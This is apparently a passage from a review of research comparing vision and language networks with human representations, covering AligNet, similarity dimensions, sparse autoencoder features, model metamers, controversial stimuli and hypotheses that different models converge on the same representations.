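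*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that meta-learning does not install a prior, because it only sets the network's starting weights, whereas a prior keeps its influence throughout learning. When Well and colleagues trained the network for longer on each language, its errors on new strings increased, most clearly in languages with many possible strings. The original experiments had stopped after 6 to 15 passes through the examples, before the increase became apparent.

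They also object that the scoring considered only the 25 most frequent strings. In one test language, each string is some number of A's followed by the same number of B's. After 1,000 examples, the longest with 16 A's, the network had a perfect score. But it correctly predicted where a string should end only up to 38 A's, while the Bayesian model had learned the rule for any number. Only about one string in five million in this language is longer than that, so the failure would hardly matter in practice, but it shows that the network had not learned the same rule.

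The network still generalised well beyond its examples. After training on only ten strings, none with more than four A's, it could correctly end strings with up to 51 A's. Training on a hundred thousand strings did not raise this limit, which was then 45. The ability to count seems to have come mostly from the starting weights, so these are an inductive bias in the ordinary sense, even if they do not amount to a prior.

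The experiment therefore supports the claim that a network can acquire a useful preference for certain grammatical structures without reading any human language, though it needed thousands of artificial languages to do so. McCoy and Griffiths propose using the method to compare theories of how children learn, by giving each of several networks a different bias and checking which one learns most like a child. For a fair comparison, researchers would first have to test each network on strings much longer than any in its training, to check that it had acquired the intended bias.

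## Changing a model to make it more human-like

Researchers can also change one thing about a trained network and check whether it then matches people better. This gives stronger evidence than comparing existing networks, which usually differ in several ways at once. If the changed network improves and a control version without the change does not, those other differences can't explain the improvement. Researchers can also use the changed network to test whether a closer match has any practical use.

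### What a comparison of 491 networks suggests

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, asked whether networks that represent pictures as people do also learn better from a few examples. They began with a theoretical case in which a teacher describes an unseen object by answering questions such as "Is it more like a cat than a car?" The student interprets the answers by their own sense of what resembles what. If the two disagree on a share ε of such comparisons, each answer conveys only

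C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information, instead of one full bit. At 10% disagreement C is 0.53, so the student needs nearly twice as many answers as with perfect agreement. At 30% the student needs over eight times as many, and at 50% the answers are worthless. Above 50% they become useful again, because a student who knows that most of the answers are wrong can reverse them all. Learning should therefore be easiest at very high or very low agreement and hardest in the middle.

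The researchers looked for this U-shape in 491 vision networks, using more than 425,000 human similarity judgements. They gave each network between 1 and 80 examples of each category in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The five networks that matched people best learned best, but the five that matched people least did better than five from the middle. The order was the same on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that most networks misclassify. By one measure of the match, the top five averaged 60% correct, the middle five 10% and the bottom five 31%.

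This curved relationship accounted for about 20% of the variation in how well models learned from one example per category, after adjusting for accuracy on ImageNet. It was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the pictures people had judged.

The result supports the theory less firmly than it appears to. The theory predicts a low point at 50% agreement, but the statistical test measured how far each network was from the average network, even if that average wasn't 50%. Networks of the same family also clustered together. All the BEiT networks, for example, matched people very poorly and learned well, so a few families could produce much of the curve. Some training choices, such as pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet, also seemed to improve both the match and the learning, which would make the two rise together even if neither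 affected the other. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that a close match is often sufficient for good learning but not necessary. Testing whether it causes good learning requires changing the match and measuring the effect on learning.

### How AligNet works

Muttenthaler and colleagues developed AligNet, a method for transferring human similarity judgements to existing vision networks. They also tried training each network directly on the odd-one-out choices in THINGS. Those choices cover only 1,854 photographs, and a network can fit them without learning much about other pictures. The directly trained networks almost always became worse at learning ImageNet categories from one example, and they predicted THINGS choices less well than networks trained with AligNet.

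AligNet instead uses the human choices to adjust one network, the teacher, and then has the teacher judge a much larger set of pictures:

1. **Adjust the teacher.** The teacher is a large version of SigLIP, the caption-matching network. The researchers leave the network itself unchanged and fit a linear adjustment of its vectors to the THINGS choices. They fit it to estimated probabilities, such as 70% of people choosing one picture, 20% another and 10% the third, so that the teacher also learns how uncertain people are. This raised its score on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%, with a ceiling of about 67%.
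2. **Choose new triplets.** The researchers sort about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters, using the teacher's adjusted vectors. They then draw ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another.
3. **Label the triplets.** For each triplet, the teacher gives a probability that each picture is the odd one out. These are pseudo-judgements, since no person has seen the triplets.
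4. **Train the students.** The researchers fine-tune other networks to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, a procedure called distillation. A penalty keeps each student's weights close to their original values.

For one triplet, the error that the student has to reduce is

*p*₁ log(*p*₁/*q*₁) + *p*₂ log(*p*₂/*q*₂) + *p*₃ log(*p*₃/*q*₃)

where the *p*'s are the teacher's probabilities and the *q*'s are the student's. The error is zero only when all three agree. If the teacher's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student's are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, both pick the same odd one out, but the student still has something to learn about the other two pictures.

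### A closer match, especially on broad distinctions

The unmodified networks were weakest on triplets of quite different things, and AligNet helped most there. The table shows how often each network chose the same picture as most participants on these broad triplets. It includes two partial versions of the method. One only applies a linear adjustment, fitted to THINGS, to the network's own vectors. The other trains the network to copy an unadjusted teacher, so it uses no human similarity judgements.

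| Network | Unmodified | Linear adjustment only | Copying an unadjusted teacher | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 35.5% | 41.8% | 57.8% | 68.6% |
| ViT-B | 36.1% | 41.0% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| CapPa | 43.0% | 66.7% | 53.6% | 66.1% |
| SigLIP | 46.9% | 68.2% | 51.7% | 68.5% |
| DINOv1 | 52.4% | 57.8% | 55.9% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% | 66.1% | 49.4% | 68.6% |

The full breakdown comes from the preprint by Muttenthaler and colleagues, and the published article confirms the range of the AligNet scores. On triplets from within one category the gains were smaller, and DINOv1, which had started with the best score, did not improve. At category boundaries every network ended between 93% and 94%. (The article's main text gives 93.24% for ViT-L, but it also reports a relative gain of 0.62% over the original 93.67%. That works out at about 94.2%, the figure in the preprint.)

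The improvement extended to human data that the teacher had not learned from. In one experiment where people arranged pictures on a screen, ViT-B's correlation with their arrangements rose from 0.06 to 0.75, and DINOv2's from 0.49 to 0.74. But AligNet did not clearly improve on the partial versions at matching people's ratings of how similar different fruits, vegetables or pieces of furniture were to one another.

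All the AligNet scores on broad triplets are above 61.9%, the level of agreement among people. A network can exceed this level by reliably giving the majority answer. Five people saw each triplet, and the researchers calculated human agreement by comparing each person with the majority of the other four. If people chose the three pictures 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, a person would match the majority of four others 62% of the time, with ties broken at random, while a network that always gave the most popular answer would match the majority of five 88% of the time. People disagree more about some real triplets than others, so the highest achievable score is uncertain, but the networks may still be well below it.

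AligNet also made the networks uncertain about the triplets that people find hard. On broad triplets, the unmodified networks' uncertainty was almost unrelated to how long people took to answer. The article reports correlations of 0.48 to 0.51 after AligNet, while the preprint's supplement describes them as close to 0.4, which would still be a large increase. For comparison, disagreement among the participants correlated 0.33 with response times, although five answers measure disagreement only roughly. The teacher was trained on people's choices and not their response times, so the students could not copy this pattern directly. The pattern was weaker in students of the unadjusted teacher, and in DINOv2 the correlation fell. The human judgements therefore strengthened the pattern beyond what distillation alone achieved.

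### How much of the practical gain comes from people

The article also reports that AligNet often made the networks more accurate. With one labelled example per category, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset, and DINOv2's accuracy on a set of pet breeds rose to 2.7 times its original level. Accuracy also improved on BREEDS, a group of tests in which the training and test pictures show different varieties of the same thing. For example, a network might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and then have to recognise poodles. On ImageNet-A, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

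Muttenthaler and colleagues present the one-example results as evidence that human-aligned representations support generalisation from little data. The control suggests a narrower conclusion, because students trained with the unadjusted teacher gained most of the same benefit on the one-example tests without any human similarity judgements. Using the adjusted teacher instead improved accuracy in 80 of 110 combinations of network and dataset, a small but statistically significant difference. Much of the gain must have come from copying a strong network. This fits the comparison of 491 networks, where distillation seemed to improve both the match with people and learning from a few examples.

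Student models learned consistently less from randomly drawn triplets than from triplets based on clusters. Triplets based on ImageNet's category labels worked as well as those based on clusters.

Human judgements may have mattered more on BREEDS. When the researchers fine-tuned the teacher's own network on AligNet, it improved on all four BREEDS tests. This network had no stronger one to copy, so the gain presumably came from the human adjustment, the choice of triplets or both.

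The benefits were also uneven. Average accuracy rose by one to two points on corrupted pictures and on drawings, sculptures and other renditions, but the SigLIP networks became slightly worse. SigLIP2, a newer and stronger network, gained little or nothing on such robustness tests and sometimes lost accuracy. The networks with the worst starting scores on BREEDS gained the most, so the average gain depends heavily on which networks the researchers chose.

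### A match on one task may not carry over to another

Before AligNet, researchers had made networks more human-like in other ways. Harmonization trains a network to rely on the parts of a picture that people consider important. DreamSim fine-tunes networks on human similarity judgements of synthetic images. gLocal fits a linear adjustment to the THINGS choices while keeping pictures close to their original neighbours. These three methods did not consistently improve predictions of people's choices in Demircan and colleagues' two learning games.

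The result for gLocal is the most surprising, because the hidden rules came from a description of the same kind of THINGS choices that gLocal had learned from. Yet on average, Harmonization and gLocal made the learner more accurate in the games. Evidently, a network can get better at finding a rule that people find easy without making the mistakes people make while learning it. The extra accuracy may be enough if the aim is to build a useful system, but not if the aim is to explain how people learn.

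Networks that more closely matched people's views of which parts of a picture are important tended to match people less well in the learning games (a correlation of −0.48). Demircan and colleagues did not test AligNet, whose much larger set of judgements might have helped where gLocal did not.

### Training on many small tasks instead of judgements

AligNet cannot explain why people have their sense of similarity, because people did not get it from training on odd-one-out choices. Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026) propose in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations* that it comes from the need to keep learning new tasks. A painter may care about an apple's colour, while a hungry person may care that it is food, so a useful representation has to make many different distinctions easy to learn.

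Testing the idea required thousands of tasks, which came from a sparse autoencoder fitted to activations from a late layer of CLIP. A sparse autoencoder re-describes a network's activations as a large set of rarely active features, many of them recognisable as concepts such as "fabric items" or "small animals". The autoencoder supplied 7,251 training tasks, each of which was to work out which pictures activate a different feature.

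In each round of training, a small sequence model saw 120 photographs, one at a time. It had to predict whether and how strongly each photograph activated the hidden feature, and it received the correct answer along with the next photograph. The feature changed each round, so the model had to work it out from the examples. This is meta-learning, as in the experiment with artificial languages, except that here the model adapts within the sequence and its weights stay fixed during a task.

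An existing vision network, which the researchers kept unchanged, converted the photographs into vectors. A linear transformation learned during training then adjusted these vectors before they reached the sequence model. After training, the researchers discarded the sequence model and kept only the transformation. The result resembles linear probing, except that the transformation was fitted without using human choices.

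They did this for four networks: SigLIP2, CLIP, DINOv3 and MAE (which learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures). They then compared the adjusted and original vectors on THINGS, the three kinds of Levels triplets and the two learning games, 24 comparisons in all. In 21 of them, the adjusted vectors very probably accounted better for people's choices. The exceptions were CLIP on triplets from within one category, and both SigLIP2 and CLIP in the game where people earned points. These probabilities measure confidence that there was an improvement, not its size.

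Three controls examined which part of the training was responsible:

| Control | What changed | Training tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multitask | A separate output for each task, so the model never has to work out which task it faces | 7,251 | Worse in 20 of 24 comparisons |
| Entangled tasks | Tasks from CLIP's raw activations in the same layer, which mix several concepts | 768 | Worse in almost all, except for SigLIP2 and CLIP in the learning games |
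| Lower-level tasks | Tasks from features in an earlier layer, such as textures and object parts | 499 | Worse in nearly all |

The multitask control is the most convincing because it used exactly the same tasks and pictures. Its result indicates that having to identify each new task contributed to the match, beyond any benefit from learning about the concepts. The other two controls are harder to interpret. Demircan and colleagues conclude that the tasks must be both disentangled and high-level, but the main version also had about nine times as many tasks as the entangled control and about fifteen times as many as the lower-level one. Greater variety alone could have produced some of the advantage. Training on 499 randomly selected high-level features would help separate these explanations.

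In brain scans of three people, the adjusted vectors predicted activity better than both the original vectors and those from the multitask control in areas that respond to faces, bodies, objects and scenes. But replacing the tasks with entangled or lower-level ones made no systematic difference, so the properties that improved the match with people's choices were not the ones that improved the match with these brain areas.

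The study used no human judgements, so it shows that a network can become more human-like without copying human similarity judgements. But it did not exclude human influence. CLIP learned from captions that people wrote, so its features probably reflect distinctions that people find worth putting into words, and the researchers acknowledge that their tasks depend on the concepts CLIP can represent. To show that the need to learn new tasks is enough by itself, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with tasks from a source that had not learned from human language.

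### Which structure was missing and which was underweighted

If a linear adjustment alone makes a network much more human-like, the network already had the relevant structure but gave it too little weight. This was true of SigLIP, CapPa and DINOv2, which the linear adjustment alone brought to within three points of their AligNet scores on broad triplets. The meta-learned adjustments were also linear, so their success with DINOv3 and MAE suggests that networks can learn some of this structure from pictures without captions.

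The linear adjustment raised the scores of ViT-B, ViT-L and DINOv1 by only five or six points, whereas AligNet, which changes the whole network, raised them by 13 to 33. These networks either lacked much of the structure or held it in a form that a linear adjustment could not recover. All three were trained only on ImageNet, and the other three on larger collections. DINOv1 was trained without labels, so labels can't fully explain why the linear adjustment helped these three so little.

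Muttenthaler and colleagues also trained a ViT-B from scratch on AligNet's triplets, which contain only ImageNet photographs. It predicted THINGS choices almost as well as the pretrained networks did after AligNet, so the photographs were not the obstacle either. The teacher's judgements supplied what ordinary training on ImageNet lacked, a training signal about how very different things are related. But training on the triplets did not replace ordinary training. With one example per category, the network trained from scratch reached only about 27% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 56% for a SigLIP network of the same size.

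Label-trained networks could gain much of what they lacked without human similarity judgements. ViT-L got about two-thirds of its total gain on broad triplets from copying the unadjusted SigLIP teacher. SigLIP had learned from captions, so people still influenced the result through what they wrote about pictures. Adjusting the teacher to human choices from THINGS added another 11 points, mainly by changing how much weight the teacher gave to distinctions it already made.

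Adjusting the networks did not raise the best score on triplets from within one category. That score was 62.9%, which DINOv1 had reached before any adjustment, while agreement among people was 65.9%. Most THINGS triplets contain unrelated objects, so they offer little information about how people compare two chairs or two breeds of dog. Improving the score would probably require human judgements of similar objects.

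## Looking inside models: dimensions, features and invariances

Suppose a person groups objects by kind and a network groups them by roundness. Given pictures of a lemon, an orange and a ladder, both will pick the ladder as the odd one out. Given a banana, an orange and a tennis ball, the person will pick the ball and the network will pick the banana. An overall score averages over many such cases, so it measures how often two systems agree but not why. To find the reasons, researchers split similarity into separate dimensions, examine the features inside a network, or build pictures that reveal what a network ignores.

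### One dimension at a time

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) treated VGG-16, an older convolutional network trained on ImageNet labels, as a participant in the odd-one-out task. They used 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects and computed the network's choices for 20 million triplets from the vectors in the layer just before its output.

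They then fitted both the network's choices and the 4.7 million human ones with the kind of description that Du and colleagues had used for language models. Du and colleagues had fixed the number of dimensions at 66, but here the fitting started with 150 and dropped those that applied to hardly any objects, which left 70 for the network and 68 for people.

The totals were similar, but the kinds of dimensions differed. Two raters, who did not know which dimensions came from people, classified each one as visual, semantic, mixed or unclear. They agreed on 82% of them, and a third rater settled the rest. Most human dimensions were semantic, meaning they concerned what a thing is or what it is for. The network had far more visual dimensions, such as "round" or "stringy", and more mixed ones, such as "green and organic". Other networks showed the same pattern, though it was weaker in CLIP. By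 contrast, the language models that Du and colleagues tested lacked colour dimensions that people use.

The network's similarity matrix correlated 0.55 with people's. To examine this match, Mahner and colleagues paired each human dimension with the network dimension most like it. A few pairs correlated as highly as 0.80, and the correlations declined gradually across the rest. The overall match depended on many dimensions, not just those few, because it took 40 of the network's dimensions to account for 95% of the variation.

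The researchers also removed dimensions one at a time to see which most influenced each choice. Semantic dimensions usually mattered most for people, and visual or mixed ones for the network. In a sizable share of triplets, people and the network made the same choice because of different dimensions, as with the lemon, the orange and the ladder.

These results describe how much weight the network gives to each property. They do not show that it lacks semantic information, because the choices came from unadjusted vectors, and a linear adjustment can bring out information that a network underweights. The human results also depend on the task. People had time to compare three objects, and Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that people may rely more on visual properties when recognising a single object.

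### Checking what a dimension means

A label for a dimension starts as a guess based on the pictures that score highest on it. Twelve people supplied the labels for VGG-16's dimensions. To check them, the researchers first fitted a linear formula that predicts a picture's score on each dimension from the network's activations, so that they could score new pictures. They then used it in three ways:

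- They made heat maps of the parts of a photograph that most affected each score.
- They had an image generator produce pictures with the highest possible score on a dimension.
- They changed an object's colour, shape or background and checked whether the expected scores rose or fell.

All three checks largely supported the labels, but a direct comparison with people's dimensions supported them less. For each matched pair of dimensions, the researchers looked for pictures that scored high on one and low on the other. Some animals scored very low on the network's "animal" dimension, while cages, mesh and various natural objects scored high. The network's "string" dimension included things that were not string-like, perhaps because they were thin and curved.

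The generated pictures could not have revealed this, because a generator that maximizes the score on a dimension will produce an animal if animals score highest, even if cages score almost as high. Finding the cages required an independent record of which pictures people count as animals.

### Dimensions from any similarity matrix

This approach needs odd-one-out choices, whether real or simulated. The method in *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* starts from a similarity matrix instead, so it also works with ratings, brain recordings and network activations. It looks for a table W, with a row for each item and a column for each dimension, such that

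S ≈ WWᵀ

where S is the similarity matrix and no entry of W is below zero. The scores combine into similarities as they do in the odd-one-out descriptions. The method skips any pairs that nobody has compared. To choose the number of dimensions, it hides some of the known similarities and picks the number that best predicts them.

Separating the dimensions also makes it easier to test a specific idea, such as whether a brain area distinguishes living from non-living things. RSA compares a matrix for that one property with the whole similarity matrix. If four unrelated properties contribute equally to the whole matrix, each has a correlation of only 0.5 with it. If half of the total variation is noise, the correlation falls to about 0.35. The new method compares the property with the single dimension that best fits it. In simulations, it detected real properties at noise levels where RSA missed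 them.

The simulations favoured the new method, because the researchers built the data from the kind of additive dimensions it assumes and gave it the correct number of dimensions. It recovered the dimensions less well when they overlapped heavily. Still, it produced useful dimensions from real word-association data, even though only 1.27% of the possible word pairs had a positive association. Those dimensions predicted separate human ratings of the words, with correlations from 0.59 for familiarity to 0.84 for pleasantness.

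The paper warns that when the method uses too many dimensions, the extra ones can look meaningful even though they only fit noise. The method also analyses each dataset separately, so anyone comparing a network with people has to match up the dimensions afterwards.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder decomposes a network's activations rather than its similarities. Researchers use it because single units are often hard to interpret. A network can apparently represent more features than it has units by spreading each feature over many units, so one unit may respond to several unrelated things.

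The autoencoder is a small network with two stages. The encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a much longer list of feature strengths *f* and sets all but the *k* largest to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild *x* from the few that remain:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here *b* is a fixed vector, and each *d* is one feature's direction in the network's activations. Training adjusts both stages to make the rebuilt vector as close as possible to the original. In one recent study, a vector of 768 numbers became a list of 7,680 features, of which only 38 could be active at once. With so few allowed, training favours directions useful for many pictures.

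Training rewards accurate reconstruction, whether or not the features match human concepts. People name the features later, usually after looking at the pictures that activate each one most. Suppose the top nine pictures for a feature all show small animals. The feature might respond to small animals, to fur seen close up, or to a blurred lawn behind a small object, since all nine pictures could contain all of these. It might also respond more weakly to slippers, which would not appear among the top nine. The same doubt applies to the features that Demircan and colleagues used as training tasks, some of which had names like "small animals".

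### Can people predict where a feature will respond?

One way to test whether people understand a feature is to ask them to predict how it will respond to new pictures. Earlier studies showed participants some pictures that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then asked which of two new pictures would activate it strongly. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this design. When they replaced the strongly activating pictures with middling ones that revealed almost nothing about the unit, participants were still right 60% of the time for one network and 54% for another, compared with 50% for guessing, evidently because they could work out some answers by elimination.

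In the new test, participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a sparse-autoencoder feature, heat maps showing where the feature responded, and a synthetic picture made to activate it. They then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. A click scored 50 on a spot with average activation and 100 on the strongest spot. In a second task, participants described features in their own words and rated their confidence. The researchers measured how similar the descriptions were across participants and how well they fitted the pictures. The analysis covered 13,400 responses from 377 people.

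| Network | Main training | Click score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Matching captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | No labels | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Matching captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | No labels | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People scored lower on the features of all four newer networks than on those of ViT-B, the label-trained network of the same size. They scored lowest on DINOv2's features in both tasks but were most confident about them, so people can feel sure of a feature's meaning and be wrong. A network's accuracy at classifying pictures was not significantly related to how well people understood its features.

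People understood features better when the features responded to a small, definite part of a picture. Across the six networks, the click score had a correlation of 0.91 with this property and 0.84 with agreement with people's broad similarity judgements on THINGS. It had no significant correlation with agreement on fine distinctions. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) reports that fine-grained agreement was high in all the networks, which leaves little variation to correlate with the click score.

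The link with broad similarity is based on six networks and is one of at least 27 correlations in the study, so its p-value of 0.036 is weak support. It also conflicts with the scores on the Levels dataset, where the unmodified ViT-B matched people on broad triplets much less often than SigLIP or DINOv2 did. Colin and colleagues also used Levels and found a correlation of 0.71, which would be impossible if their networks had ranked in that order. The two studies must have used different versions of the networks or measured agreement differently, and that choice could change the relationship.

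### Features that are wider than the concept

Letters make a good test for language models because nobody disputes which words begin with *b*. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examined 36 sparse autoencoders. For each letter of the alphabet, it compared the set of tokens (words or word fragments) beginning with that letter to the best-fitting set marked out by the autoencoder's features. The two sets were nearly identical in only 5% of the 936 cases, and no single feature matched a letter exactly.

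In 55% of cases, the set covered almost all the tokens that began with the letter (typically 97%) but was much too wide. It was typically 2.7 times as large as it should have been, so only about 36% of its members began with the letter. The features represented something closer to "this letter is near the start". The paper reports that common ways of scoring features, including tests on held-out examples, hide this difference.

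The feature and the concept therefore apply to different sets of words. A researcher who tested the feature on words such as "bat" and "bread" would find that it responded correctly, and might never try a word such as "able".

### Metamers

A dimension or feature describes what a network responds to. Researchers can also look for differences that it ignores. Human vision has a well-known example in colour. Two lights can contain different mixtures of wavelengths but look identical because they affect the eye's receptors in the same way. Scientists call such pairs metamers. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks as follows:

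1. Show the network a photograph and record the activations in one layer.
2. Start a new picture from random noise.
3. Adjust its pixels repeatedly, leaving the network unchanged, so that the layer's activations move closer to those for the photograph.
4. Keep the result only if the two sets of activations match far better than those for random pairs of pictures, and the network gives both pictures the same label.
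5. Ask people what the new picture shows.

In these networks, each layer depends only on the layers before it, so once two pictures match at one layer they also match at all later ones. If people ignored the same differences as the network, they should still recognise a metamer of a dog as a dog, even if it looked unlike the original.

People chose among sixteen categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Metamers from early layers still resembled the photographs, and people recognised them. Their accuracy fell for later layers and was close to chance for the last ones. Many of the late-layer metamers looked like noise, yet the networks labelled them correctly. The result held for ten standard vision networks, including five with larger training sets, and for networks trained without labels. Two speech-recognition networks gave similar results when people tried to identify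 words in matching sounds.

Training on restyled pictures, which raises a network's shape bias, did not make its metamers easier to recognise. Adversarial training, which uses pictures altered to fool the network, helped a lot, though people still did not fully recognise metamers from the late layers. Training on random alterations of the same size did not have this effect. Among adversarially trained networks, those that were harder to fool did not have significantly more recognisable metamers. A network's ability to predict brain activity also did not reliably indicate how recognisable its metamers were.

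Other networks also failed to recognise most late-layer metamers of standard networks, and those they did recognise tended to be the ones people recognised. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems peculiar to that network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this interpretation. Its pictures, made to match several networks at once, could look natural and recognisable even for late layers.

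Individual people might have peculiarities like these too, but nobody can make human metamers in the same way, because the procedure requires a complete record of a system's internal responses. Feather and colleagues reply that these peculiarities are not an unavoidable part of recognition, because changing a network's training or design greatly reduced them.

The test is more informative when a network fails than when it passes. A program that copied every pixel would pass, since its only metamer of a photograph would be the photograph itself. The outcome may also depend on how researchers search for equivalent pictures. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a different search, which found pictures much further from the original. For the late layers of standard networks, other networks recognised these pictures far more often than they recognised metamers. So a network can treat a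 photograph as equivalent both to noise and to quite different pictures of the same thing. Metamers prove that these equivalent pictures include noise, but they don't show what share of them is noise.

### Controversial stimuli

Ordinary photographs often can't show which of two accurate networks is more like people, because both give the right answer. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) describes a hypothetical network that tells pets from wild animals by the traces a camera leaves in the image. This would work because owners tend to photograph their pets with phones, while professionals tend to photograph wild animals with better cameras. The network would look accurate on more photographs like these, as did the classifier that had learned to apply "wolf" to snow.

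They therefore built pictures on which two networks disagree. To find a picture that network A labels 7 and network B labels 3, they started from noise and adjusted the pixels to raise the score

c = the smallest of: A's probability for 7, 1 − A's probability for 3, B's probability for 3, 1 − B's probability for 7

If network A gives 0.9 for 7 and 0.1 for 3, while network B gives 0.8 for 3 and 0.2 for 7, the score is 0.8. The researchers counted a picture as controversial if its score was at least 0.75. Any answer a person gives is then evidence against at least one of the networks, and nobody needs to decide in advance what the picture shows.

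In the first experiment, 30 people saw 720 controversial pictures and 100 ordinary handwritten digits, and rated how likely each digit was to be in each picture. In the second, 60 people judged small pictures of animals and vehicles. Many pictures on which two standard classifiers disagreed looked meaningless to people, although both classifiers were confident about them.

The networks that best predicted people's ratings were trained to learn what the pictures in each category look like, as well as to tell the categories apart. The best network in the second experiment had the same architecture as one of the standard classifiers and differed mainly in this extra training goal, so comparing the two is fairly well controlled. But the best network's advantage over adversarially trained networks was not significant on the controversial pictures alone.

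The model that best predicted people's judgements of controversial digits was worse than the standard classifiers at predicting their judgements of normal digits. A ranking based on familiar pictures is therefore weak evidence of which network's inductive biases are closest to people's, since those biases matter most when the training examples give little guidance. Controversial pictures have the opposite weakness, because they come from regions of image space that people may never encounter. In both experiments, every network fell short of the noise ceiling.

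A follow-up, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), tested four current networks that resist adversarial alterations, using pictures designed to make them disagree. An image generator was used so that all 1,008 pictures contained object-like forms. On average, each network gave its intended category a probability of 0.99 relative to the rival category. Sixty people largely agreed on how to categorize the pictures, but none of the networks matched their choices significantly more often than chance.

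The networks' equal scores mean that none of them stood out as closer to people than the others. The scores don't measure how often the networks would agree with people on ordinary photographs. If researchers score people's answers as a choice between the two rival categories, each picture gives a point to exactly one of its two networks, so the four networks must average 50% however human-like they are. The pictures do show that a network can resist small alterations and still make confident mistakes about objects that most people identify in the same way.

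## Whether different models converge on the same representations

The experiments so far have found human-like structure in some networks and not in others, but they don't explain why a network should learn human concepts. One possible reason is that the world has regularities that any good predictor must capture. If so, people and capable networks should end up with similar concepts even though they learn differently, and networks should become more alike as they improve. Most of the recent evidence comes from comparing networks with one another, which researchers can do without any human data.

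### Why capable learners might agree

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls his version of this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he observes that most details of a thing have no effect on anything far away from it. A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, but an engineer needs only a few numbers, such as its temperature, pressure and volume, to work out how hard it will push on a piston. Wentworth proposes that most human concepts are short summaries of this kind, and that many kinds of learner will find approximately the same ones. He adds in a set of slides that something like this must often be true for science to work as it does.

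The argument explains why such summaries are useful, but not why there should be only one good set of them. A reader's comment under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* makes this distinction and points to competing scientific schools. The best summary also depends on what a learner needs to predict. Temperature, pressure and volume are enough to predict how the piston behaves, but not whether the gas will burn. A later critique, *Natural Abstractions*, separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from Wentworth's mathematical description of them, so the hypothesis could be true even if his mathematics is wrong.

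*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) similarly proposes that as neural networks grow and train on more varied data, their representations approach a shared statistical model of the reality behind the data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall, with photographs and sentences as the shadows. The paper gives three reasons to expect this convergence. Each extra task rules out some representations that would have been good enough for fewer tasks. Larger networks can get closer to the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend to favour simple solutions, which narrows the range further.

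They also work out an idealised case. Suppose a learner sees things that occur close together in time and learns to tell these pairs from random ones. Its best solution gives *a* and *b* a similarity that equals, up to a constant,

log [ P(*a* and *b* together) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*)) ]

If dogs appear in 10% of scenes, leashes in 5% and both in 4%, they occur together eight times as often as chance would predict, so their similarity is log 8, or about 2.1. If every event has exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events share either, then the pictures of any two events occur together as often as the sentences for those events. A learner that sees only pictures will therefore arrive at the same similarities as one that reads only text.

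Real pictures and sentences do not correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech" and that words leave out much of what it is like to watch a solar eclipse. The result also concerns frequencies in the training data, so if dogs are on leashes more often in people's photographs than in life, both learners will learn the frequency in the photographs.

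Two networks can both perform well without learning the same representations, even when they are very simple. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) analyses a simplified network that can develop identical representations, and shows that most of the network's best solutions do not have this property. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows why, using small networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. The output layer can undo any stretching of the internal representation, so many different representations give the same output. With ordinary training, none of 48 pairs of networks met the researchers' standard for agreement on neighbours or distances, however much data they had. With weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, the pairs agreed reliably once they had enough data. Weight decay gave the networks a shared inductive bias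 that the data and the task had not supplied, which made them converge.

### Sharing neighbours without sharing distances

To test for convergence, researchers show two networks the same items and compare how each network arranges them. The two most common measures can give very different results, as a small example shows. Two systems each place six things along a line:

| System | Dog | Wolf | Car | Van | Apple | Pear |
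|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| B | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

Nearest-neighbour overlap is the average share of an item's *k* nearest neighbours that are the same in both systems. With *k* set to 1, the overlap here is 1, because dog and wolf are each other's nearest neighbours in both systems, as are car and van, and apple and pear. Random arrangements of *n* items would score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, which is 0.2 for these six items.

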